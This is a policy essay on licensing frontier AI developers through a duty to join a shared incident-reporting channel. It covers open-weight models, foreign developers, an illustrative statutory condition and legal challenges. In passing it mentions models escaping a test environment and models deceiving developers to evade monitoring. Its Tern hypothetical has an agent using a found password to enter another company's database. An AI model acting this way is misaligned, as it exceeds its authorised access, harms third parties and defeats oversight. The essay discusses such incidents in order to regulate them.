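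ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the administration has considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, but it was unclear in November whether the idea would go ahead. The committees proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product. A public register of hosted developers connected to the shared system would be simpler, and a cloud host could check it in seconds, but it would not show whether those developers were reporting honestly.

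Part of the system for receiving reports is already operating. California and the EU have reporting offices, and the Frontier Model Forum has a private channel. But none of them has to warn every developer, so a developer whose model has the same fault as a rival's might never hear of it. American technical capacity has also been unreliable. In mid-2026, Ball described reports that CAISI staff had spent weeks under a stop-work order and could not contact other agencies. CAISI still evaluated GLM-5.2 and found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the best closed American models.

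### Forty releases in one lead time

The FAA published its ADS-B rule almost ten years before the deadline. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists release dates 84 days apart for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. At that pace, a developer could release about 40 models during a lead time as long as the FAA's, and rivals would release more. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) lists three new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in September and one each from Google and Moonshot in October. At the 84-day pace, one developer could release four models even in the one-year delay before the FRONTIER Act's registration duty would take effect.

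Ball doubted that a safety standard written in June 2026 would still be relevant by September. He also thought developers might eventually change a model's weights every day, or give each user a slightly different version. It would then be unclear when a rule triggered by the release of "a model" applies.

Rapid model releases are a much smaller problem for a shared channel than for a test. A record of a stolen payment card remains useful whichever model the card's user tries to misuse, and an incident form still works when a stronger model appears. Officials might have to add fields for agents that work unattended, but developers could update their software centrally. Developers could probably join a working channel with about as much notice as British gambling operators had for GAMSTOP.

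Fast releases also make permission to sell more valuable. Ball points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months, before competitors catch up. If a developer replaces its model every 84 days, a 45-day suspension takes away more than half of a model's time as the developer's newest. Few developers would accept such a loss to avoid filing reports.

### Models that anyone can run

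Open-weight models escape most of this control once they are published. The House Homeland Security Committee says removing their safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. As of August, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly didn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

How much this matters depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's estimates of this gap, which can be compared with the others.

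| What the estimate measures | Source | Date | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model (Chinese) | Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open-weight model | Raschka | December 2026 | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber ability | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
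| Cyber ability | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

Most of these estimates put the lag between three and seven months. If a hosted model gained a new ability to break into computer networks on 1 January, people could download a model with the same ability some time between the start of April and the start of August. Until then, anyone who wanted that ability would have to go through a developer bound by the condition. Each new hosted model starts another such period, so the condition would always cover some abilities. But at one release every 84 days, it would cover only those of a developer's newest one to three models.

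Requiring developers to join the shared system before deployment could also shorten the time by which open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. If joining delayed every hosted release by 30 days and open-weight developers kept to their own schedules, a 93-day lag would fall to 63 days. If those developers depend on copying hosted models' answers, as American agencies allege, the delay would slow them too.

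American companies are adopting open-weight models quickly, though the figures vary by source. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that these models' share of business traffic on the data platform Databricks rose from 7.3 per cent in July 2026 to 30.9 per cent in November. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that they handled 56 per cent of traffic at Vercel in August but received only 14 per cent of spending. Menlo Ventures puts them at 19 per cent of business use and 4 per cent of spending. Their share of spending understates their importance because they are cheap. The platforms' figures may also miss companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines.

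A duty on cloud hosts might push more companies to run models on their own hardware. *The state of open source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, found that the best model able to run on one server scored ten points below the leader on a general index, and the best on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. This suggests that these models would be hard to control through data centres, because a fairly good model can run on a single machine even though training a frontier model takes an enormous installation.

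### Developers abroad

Most of the open-weight models that American companies use come from China, where American regulators have no direct authority. Chinese models receive 89 per cent of what these companies spend on open-weight AI, according to a survey reported by 凤凰网. The threat of exclusion means little to a Chinese developer that earns nothing when a company such as Airbnb downloads its model. This may be changing, since the House Homeland Security Committee found that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

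The United States has also hesitated to use its existing powers. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Listing them might not have affected downloads much. Zhipu was already on the list in November, and its GLM-5.2 is one of the two models that Coinbase made its default.

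American companies that use foreign models are easier to regulate than the models' developers. DoorDash said it could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although replacing one embedded in a larger system would take about six months. A refusal duty could be effective for legitimate businesses, which have lawyers and auditors, but it would not stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy.

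### Use before release

The models that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July were not on sale, so a condition on release would not have applied to them. Ball expects internal use to grow, because the leading developers plan to use much of their computing power for models that do AI research. Raschka notes that developers may have reached a given score privately before any public model did. The world's most capable model at a given moment may therefore be unreleased, and so not covered by such a condition.

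A release condition could make this worse. A developer that found the shared system burdensome might keep its best model to itself for longer and sell a weaker one. The prospect of losing sales discourages this today. But if the research a model does became worth more to its developer than the revenue from selling access, withholding permission would be a much weaker threat.

Partly for this reason, Ball would regulate the developer as an organisation and have licensed auditors examine how it uses its own models. An organisation-wide duty would cover a model from the day anyone at the company first ran it. But the regulator would still need the company's records or an insider to learn that the model existed.

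### Does a partial condition help?

A sceptic could argue that the comparison with aircraft and telephones fails. Unlike a phone company that nobody connects to, an AI model outside the shared system works just as well as one inside it, and the price difference already draws customers away from the hosted developers. Rules that bind only those developers would add to their costs and could speed up the move to models that nobody monitors. This objection is serious because the share of open-weight models in the Databricks figures quadrupled in four months without any mandate.

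One argument for a partial condition is that developers of hosted models still sell the most capable models and earn most of the revenue. If incidents occur roughly in proportion to use, Menlo Ventures' figures imply that about 81 per cent of those in American businesses would involve closed models. Developers would still learn a great deal from a common reporting channel that missed the rest. The lag before open models catch up also gives people who defend computer systems several months to prepare, while the newest abilities are available only through developers that can watch for misuse.

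The answer probably depends on which shared safety system is being required. Incident reporting is useful even when it is incomplete, so requiring it seems worthwhile even if the rule covers only hosted models. A shared list of banned customers needs full coverage, because a banned person could switch to a downloaded model that is only a few months behind in capability. The list might still stop impatient or unskilled people, and fraud that depends on thousands of accounts, but it would be a poor basis for promising the public protection from a patient expert.

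Better records of misuse would help to settle the argument. Several large South Korean financial institutions suffered break-ins in September and October 2026, and the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Anthropic has described many operations that relied on its hosted models. Neither source provides a representative sample. If investigators recorded which model the offender used in every serious case, and found that most cases involved hosted services, a partial condition would look much stronger. It would look weaker if users banned by developers regularly reappeared using downloaded models.

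The other thing to measure is how quickly defenders repair weaknesses in the time they get. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A rule that binds only hosted models could prevent many attacks if organisations usually repair serious weaknesses within four months of a hosted model finding them. But if repairs usually take a year, attackers with downloaded models would have months to exploit the same weaknesses.

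## How could a licence condition for frontier AI be written?

An official can check whether a developer is connected to a shared incident channel without judging whether its model is safe. A licence condition that required only this connection could be short and fairly easy to enforce. Most published licensing proposals involve the harder task of judging the model.

### What the licensing proposals ask for

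Anderljung and colleagues would require a developer to hold a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and to keep meeting safety standards to retain it. The assessed risk would determine how freely the developer could release a model. If the assessment was inconclusive, the developer might have to monitor the model closely for 12 months. If a model had both safe and dangerous uses, the developer might have to check customers' identities or forbid some uses. Anderljung and colleagues thought such licences were justified only for the riskiest AI activities, and worried that acting too early could lock in bad rules.

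Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the FAA's process for approving new aircraft designs. A developer would need authorisation before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. The developer would then run the experiments, and officials would watch some and repeat others, perhaps without saying in advance which. A model that passed would get a card stating how the developer may deploy it. Unusual designs would face extra requirements, just as the FAA set 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380.

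Salvador designed this process for developers that released a new generation of models every one to two years. A developer that releases a model every 84 days could have several applications in progress at once, and the regulator would need far more staff.

Later proposals change what officials would judge. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would score a system for one use on five dimensions, including how well people can control and audit it. The full plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would hold each large developer's safety framework to a federal minimum that could rise but not fall. Government examiners would check whether the framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it.

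These proposals include little about systems that developers would share. Anderljung and colleagues recommend channels for incident reports, but mainly so that a developer can reassess the risk of a model it has already released. Under ARI's plan, developers would report incidents to the government, and examiners' combined findings would inform the next set of standards. A rival developer whose model has the same fault would need a warning well before those standards are issued.

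### An illustrative condition

The text below is an illustration, and no legislature has proposed it. It covers only incident reporting.

1. This condition applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It covers models that the company uses only internally.
2. The company must report each listed incident to the common channel within 72 hours of discovering it, in the current format. It must answer warnings from the channel within 24 hours.
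3. A private operator that the regulator has certified runs the channel. The operator must meet the regulator's security standard, and must warn other members of any fault they may share without naming the company that reported it.
4. The company may not offer a model to the public until it has passed a test of its connection. If the operator gives no result within ten working days, the company may go ahead.
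5. Cloud hosts and app stores may not serve a covered company that is missing from the public register. They have five working days to act after the regulator removes a company.
6. A licence lasts two years. If a company misses a report, the regulator must give it ten days to answer, and may then stop it from releasing models and taking new customers. If the company still does not comply within 30 days, the regulator may remove it from the register. The company may appeal to a court at either stage.
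7. Companies with models already on the market have six months to connect.
8. The regulator must replace or reconfirm the reporting format every two years. The old format stays in force until it does.

### Choices and their costs

The two tests for coverage come from ARI's plan. The spending test matters because anyone can download a large model and adapt it. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model counts the computing used for the original model as well as for the adaptation, so a small company that adapted a very large model could arguably become a frontier developer itself. The drawback of a spending test is that it leaves out a dangerous model that someone adapted cheaply.

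The condition applies to the developer rather than to each model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended the same approach for federal reviews, because the abilities of current systems come from combining a base model with surrounding software and computing power. Applying the condition to the developer also avoids most disputes over when an update counts as a new model. The FRONTIER Act, for example, lists publishing the weights and adding a feature as substantial changes. The drawback is that a reporting failure over one minor model puts the whole business at risk.

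The list of incidents could start with those in the U.S. House of Representatives bill, which include theft of model weights, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. It should also include any case in which a model leaves its test environment or enters a system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. A general duty to report anything serious would cover more unforeseen incidents, but two companies could interpret it differently. Salvador prefers specific requirements that a developer can show it has met, but accepts that early rules may have to rely more on principles. Since 72 hours is too short for a full investigation, the reporting format would have to allow a brief notice first and a complete account later.

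Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing outside verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Keeping the reporting format in a separate document has the same advantage, because the regulator can change it without asking the legislature. The deadline and the duty to warn other developers belong in the law, since developers would gain the most from weakening them.

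A warning could help attackers if it leaked before developers had fixed the fault. The operator might therefore have to send a vague alert first and the details later. Telling only officials would reduce the chance of a leak, but it would leave rivals as uninformed as they are under the Californian and European rules.

CBRS coordinators compete for customers, but between them they serve hundreds of thousands of radios. If five AI developers each paid an operator $2 million a year, the market would be worth $10 million a year, hardly enough to support several operators with staff on call at night. A single operator that has to bid for the work every five years seems more realistic. It might do little to improve the service between bids, and the regulator would need a copy of its data in case it failed. A government office could run the channel instead, but developers may be less willing to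 admit mistakes directly to the body that can suspend them.

To test a connection, the operator would send the developer several invented incidents, some at night, and check that complete reports came back on time. It would also send a warning and check whether anyone acted on it. Approving the model itself would protect the public more if the approval were reliable, but Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open question whether safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) suit a technology that changes so fast.

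Drug regulation offers a precedent for letting a company go ahead when the operator is late. A 1938 law gave the US regulator 60 days to block an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster. Automatic approval would be reckless for a dangerous model, but it is much less risky for a reporting connection because the operator can finish testing the connection after the release.

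The refusal duty has little effect on a developer with its own data centres, so the regulator also needs the power to suspend a licence directly. The period of five working days is longer than the one phone carriers get because a hospital or bank may need time to switch to another model. Removing the refusal duty would avoid disrupting those customers, but it would make it easier for a developer abroad to ignore the condition.

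Chips could enforce a licence without any host's help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would need a time-limited cryptographic licence for tasks such as very large training runs. A regulator could stop a developer from running those tasks by not renewing the licence, though the devices might still allow a basic set of safe actions. This could be harder to evade than a legal order, but it would require new hardware and give whoever issued the licences something close to a remote off-switch.

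Suspension for a missed report would be too slow to stop a dangerous model. ARI would add a separate emergency power allowing named senior officials to halt a model immediately. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow 45 days.

Companies with existing models get six months to connect. A permanent exemption would save them some work but slow the system's start, as one did with eCall. For weights that a developer has already published, the duty could cover only what the developer later learns about them.

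American rules take a long time to change, so a two-year review is less slow than it may sound. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that White House review of a significant proposed rule can take up to 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule up to 90 more. That is up to 240 days, not counting drafting, or nearly three model releases at the 84-day pace. Congress could set shorter deadlines or exempt the format from White House review, but outsiders would then have less chance to catch mistakes. ARI's whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider a bad rule, but it also gives companies a reason to wait for the rule to lapse.

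### One model, from application to suspension

Suppose a company called Tern has trained a model called Kestrel with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and spent $400 million on training in the past year. Tern applies for a licence on 1 March. The operator sends Tern four invented incidents, and one of Tern's reports leaves out which tools the model could use. Tern corrects its software and passes on 10 March. The regulator adds Tern to the register, and Kestrel goes on sale two days later.

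On 3 June, Tern's staff discover that a Kestrel agent working for a customer has used a password it found to open another company's database. Tern has until 6 June to report this. Its lawyers decide that nobody was harmed and that the customer had authorised the search, so Tern doesn't file a report. On 20 June the owner of the database complains to the operator, which finds no matching report and tells the regulator. The regulator gives Tern ten days from 22 June to answer, rejects its explanation, and suspends its licence on 6 July.

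Tern's existing customers keep their service, but it can't release a new model or take new customers. Tern appeals and also files the missing report on 8 July, because the regulator could remove it from the register on 5 August, which would require its cloud host to cut it off. The operator sends an anonymous warning on 9 July. Another developer finds that its own agents use discovered passwords in the same way. The regulator checks Tern's records, finds no other missing reports, and lifts the suspension on 27 July.

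Tern has lost 21 days of new sales, a quarter of an 84-day release cycle, because it chose not to file a report. The other developer also received its warning about a month late. If the database's owner had noticed nothing, the warning might never have come, because a connection test cannot show that a company has withheld a report. The regulator would have to rely on victims, whistleblowers and spot checks of developers' records to find such omissions.

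### Relief for small developers

If joining the channel costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.05 per cent of it and a company with $50 million pays 10 per cent. Comparing the fee with revenue somewhat exaggerates the burden, because any company that the condition covers has spent at least $100 million on training, and the fee would be at most 5 per cent of that. The fee could still matter to a company that relies on investors' money to keep operating.

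The table compares ways to reduce the burden. It assumes that five developers have a combined revenue of $20 billion, and that $3 million of each developer's cost is for software that the regulator could have written once and given away.

| Relief | Company with $50 million in revenue pays | Company with $10 billion in revenue pays | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million (10%) | $5 million (0.05%) | Discourages new companies |
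| Exemption below a revenue threshold | Nothing | $5 million (0.05%) | Some incidents go unreported |
| Shared fund, in proportion to revenue | $62,500 (0.125%) | $12.5 million (0.125%) | The largest company pays for its rivals |
| Free reference software | $2 million (4%) | $2 million (0.02%) | A bug could affect every developer |
| Free software and a shared fund | $25,000 (0.05%) | $5 million (0.05%) | The public pays for the software, and a bug could affect every developer |

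Combining free software with a shared fund looks best. The large company pays no more than it would without any relief, and the small one pays almost nothing. A developer that distrusted the free software could write its own, as long as the replacement passed the same test. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold is simpler to administer, but a small rise in revenue could then trigger a large bill. If the threshold were $60 million, a company that grew from $59 million to $61 million would owe $5 million. Anderljung and colleagues suggest government subsidies for smaller organisations, which would spare the large developers but cost taxpayers more.

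### Would it survive a legal challenge?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher, who work at AI safety organisations, think that training algorithms probably qualify, because engineers write them for other engineers to read, but that model weights probably don't, because they instruct a machine. They still advise lawmakers to assume strong protection. On that assumption, requiring a licence to release a model would be an administrative prior restraint. Courts allow these if the standards are clear, the decision is prompt, the applicant can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal.

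The illustrative condition could meet these requirements fairly easily. The connection test has a clear pass mark and a ten-day limit, though the text should also place the burden of proof on the regulator. Because the test doesn't depend on what the model writes, courts would probably ask only whether the rule substantially serves an important public interest. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a weapon depends on content, so the government might have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could sometimes show this, since the Supreme Court has upheld limits on speech that would help terrorist groups.

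The duty to report raises a separate problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts have been fairly tolerant of rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. An incident form is legally safer if it requires the company to report what the model did and when, but not whether the company thinks its conduct was acceptable. Submitting the form confidentially instead of publishing it should also help.

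The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, limits spot checks. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels could not have a neutral person review the demand first. A regulator would likewise need to let a developer object before handing over its logs, except in an emergency. Users have rights too, and the Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for a person's historical phone location records. Incident reports should therefore leave out customers' conversations unless investigators have obtained them lawfully.

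An American agency could not adopt the condition on its own. Courts now expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of major economic or political importance, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) they no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has general authority to restrict the release of frontier models. NIST, for instance, can publish standards but cannot enforce them. A statute should therefore expressly allow the regulator to refuse a release, suspend a licence, certify an operator and require hosts to cut off a company. Smith suggests that the regulator could be part of the Commerce Department, part of the Energy Department or a new agency.

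Trade law is less likely to stop the condition but could affect its wording. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, to prefer performance requirements, and to avoid restricting trade more than necessary. Those rules cover goods, while access to a hosted model is probably a service, which would fall under a looser agreement. A government could reduce the legal risk under both agreements by starting from the OECD's reporting format, letting foreign developers join on equal terms, and accepting reports already filed in another country. It could also invoke national security exceptions. Enforcement is weak because the WTO's appeals body stopped taking new cases in December 2019.

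### Weaker levers

Procurement could achieve some of the same results with much less legal risk. In May 2026 ARI proposed that developers be required to pass federal security reviews to remain eligible for government contracts, as index.vn reported. The government could also require them to join a reporting channel. Suppose joining costs $5 million. A developer with $100 million in government contracts and a 20 per cent profit margin would join, because it earns $20 million from them. A developer with $10 million in contracts at the same margin earns only $2 million and would rather give them up.

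Congress could instead reward members with protection from lawsuits. The broadest version would limit what victims could recover from members, but victims would bear more of the cost of accidents. ARI opposes treating compliance with federal rules as a defence against claims under state law. A narrower law could stop plaintiffs from using an incident report as evidence while letting them sue over the incident itself. Developers would then have one less reason to withhold reports, although they might still fear that a report would lead plaintiffs to other evidence.

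Insurance has worked alongside licensing in nuclear power. American reactor operators must buy private insurance, and since 1975 they have also had to contribute to a common pool if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own cover. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run their reactors. AI developers could form a similar pool and admit only companies that report incidents. Insurers have little information about how often frontier models cause serious losses, and these reports are one of the few ways they could get it. However, a pool of five companies could not cover the worst disasters people fear from AI.

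A government could start with procurement, since it can usually change the terms of new contracts without a new statute. Developers and officials could then find faults in the reporting format while the worst penalty was losing a contract.
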